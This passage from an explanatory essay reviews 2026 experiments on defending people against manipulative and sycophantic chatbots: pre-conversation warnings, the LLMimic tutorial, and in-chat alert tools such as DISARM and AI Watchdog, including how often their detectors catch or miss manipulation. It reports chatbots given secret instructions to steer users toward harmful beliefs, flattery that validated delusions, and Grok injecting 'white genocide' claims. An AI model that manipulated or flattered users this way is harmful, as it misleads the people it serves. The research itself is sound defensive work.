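Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that they didn't test their warning on chatbots that correct false beliefs or promote something beneficial. If the warning also makes those chatbots less persuasive, it could do more harm than good. Suppose chatbots would change people's minds in 100 conversations, for the better in 90 and for the worse in 10. A warning that halved both kinds of change would prevent 45 useful changes and five harmful ones. The real proportions are unknown, but *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that advice from an ordinary chatbot made people's answers more accurate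 on average, even though the chatbot was measurably sycophantic.

Longer training may have the same problem. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people act as an AI model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose the responses that earn the highest reward. They also see how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. The researchers randomly assigned 274 people to LLMimic or a video on the history of AI. Each person then met a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without giving a specific cause, or recommended a hotel.

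LLMimic lowered the odds that the chatbot would succeed by 42%, but the uncertainty interval runs from 4% to 65%. In the control group, 32.4% of people agreed to pay the chatbot that had no specific cause. If the same reduction in odds applied here, that share would fall to about 22%. Participants knew they wouldn't lose real money, so actual scam targets might behave differently.

The chatbots were less successful in all three situations, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that LLMimic seems to build a general resistance to both manipulation and legitimate persuasion. They also see some signs of better judgment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had used LLMimic offered more to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the other chatbot ($43 against $61). But the $61 average comes from only about 15 people, so these differences are weak evidence.

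### Alerts during the conversation

Software can read a conversation and point out manipulation as it happens, rather than warn people beforehand. The strongest result so far comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), in which 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them toward a harmful belief.

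About half of the participants used DISARM, a chat window with built-in alerts. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click to see the manipulative phrase, an explanation of how it worked and the hidden goal it might serve. The beliefs of DISARM users moved 3.3 points toward the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, 78% less than the 15.3 points in the group without alerts.

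This chatbot seemed to be a helpful adviser, so people can evidently resist an apparent ally when they learn exactly what it is doing. But the alerts were unrealistically good, because DISARM didn't have to detect manipulation. The chatbot recorded which tactic it was about to use, and the software read that record, which no scammer would provide. When Smith and colleagues tried an AI system that judged only the text, its labels barely agreed with those of two human readers, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two people agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.35 to 0.49, so subtle manipulation is hard for anyone to label consistently.

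The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether people with DISARM would accept good advice or how they would react to false alarms.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool with a working detector. A cartoon dog sits beside the chat and barks when the software finds one of five kinds of manipulation, such as empty flattery or unfair praise for a brand. The researchers divided 150 people into five groups of 30. Everyone planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that made ten manipulative remarks in 28 messages. The table shows how often participants followed the suggestions that accompanied them.

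| What participants received | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7% |
| A briefing before the chat | 60.0% |
| A briefing and a writing exercise before the chat | 59.3% |
| Alerts that they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alerts that they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the alerts that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. In one case, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the people who had no help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who had dismissible alerts.

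With 30 people in each group, the experiment is too small to show that these alerts work better than a briefing or than alerts that require an answer. But it is some evidence that a tool can help without making people stop and write. The alerts also seem to have worked without making people more aware of manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged any of the planned remarks, and people with alerts didn't report noticing more manipulation afterward. The barking may just have made them more reluctant to accept the chatbot's latest suggestion.

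False alarms would be a serious problem outside the laboratory. In the group with dismissable alerts, the detector caught an average of 8.7 of the ten manipulative remarks and raised 4.1 alarms about the 18 other messages. More than a third of the chatbot's messages were meant to be manipulative. If only one message in 100 were manipulative, a detector with the same error rates would raise about 26 false alarms for each manipulative message it caught, and most people would soon ignore its alerts.

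Somebody also has to install such a tool. A company that uses its chatbot to sell things has little reason to add alerts about its own sales tactics. Users could install a separate program, but those who do may already be cautious. The program would have to read private conversations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a detector that others can download and run themselves, so that a future version could keep the text on the user's device. Their prototype, however, sent it to a server.

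### A warning seen weeks earlier

In these trials, people received the warning or training immediately before or during the conversation. That is a much easier test than a public campaign, where someone who sees a poster about chatbots would have to remember it a month later, while chatting about something else with an assistant they like.

Lessons about fraud and misinformation often fade quickly, and warnings about chatbots could too. If the political warning's effect faded as fast as that of Britain's Stop! Think Fraud campaign, the 48% reduction would shrink to about 14% in six weeks.

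Repeating the warning before every conversation would keep people from forgetting it, but reading it for 15 seconds a day would take about 90 minutes a year. Herley objected to this kind of daily chore, and in practice people would soon stop reading the warning.

It would make more sense to show the warning only where the chatbot's owner has something to gain, such as in a chat run by a political campaign. A prominent notice there would reach people at the right moment without bothering those who only want a recipe. But the owner would have to display it, so it would require a law and someone to enforce it.

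### Changing the chatbot

Companies can also make the chatbot less manipulative, for example by limiting how much it writes, which protects people who never read a warning. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI systems beat human debaters mainly because they could supply far more information in the same time. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 30%. It then did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI. This limit would also make chatbots slower and less informative for everyone, so it suits a campaign's chatbot better than a general assistant.

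Sycophancy may be easier to reduce without making a chatbot less useful. The UK AI Security Institute describes research in which chatbots flattered users much more when users stated an opinion than when they asked a question. Having the model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Users can do the same by asking "Was I wrong to cancel?" instead of saying they were right to cancel. This habit is simple to teach, though users who want reassurance may not want to follow it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest chatbots could also describe the other person's point of view, or ask questions before taking a side.

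Companies may hesitate to make chatbots less flattering because people like agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave a strongly sycophantic chatbot an average of 4.47 for respect, compared with 3.66 for an objective one. A company that removed the flattery could lose users to a competitor that kept it. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports little evidence that competition or users' choices push companies toward more harmful sycophancy. Public criticism can also push companies to reduce it. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that validated users' harmful and delusional statements.

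A company can fix a model that flatters users by accident, but it won't if it wants to influence them. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed that attempt, but they might miss a subtler one. Outside campaigns and scammers don't need their own models. In most of these trials, the researchers turned ordinary commercial models into persuaders just by writing them instructions. The models' suppliers could refuse such instructions, but they would have to distinguish a manipulative campaign from a charity appeal or a doctor's effort to get patients to stop smoking.
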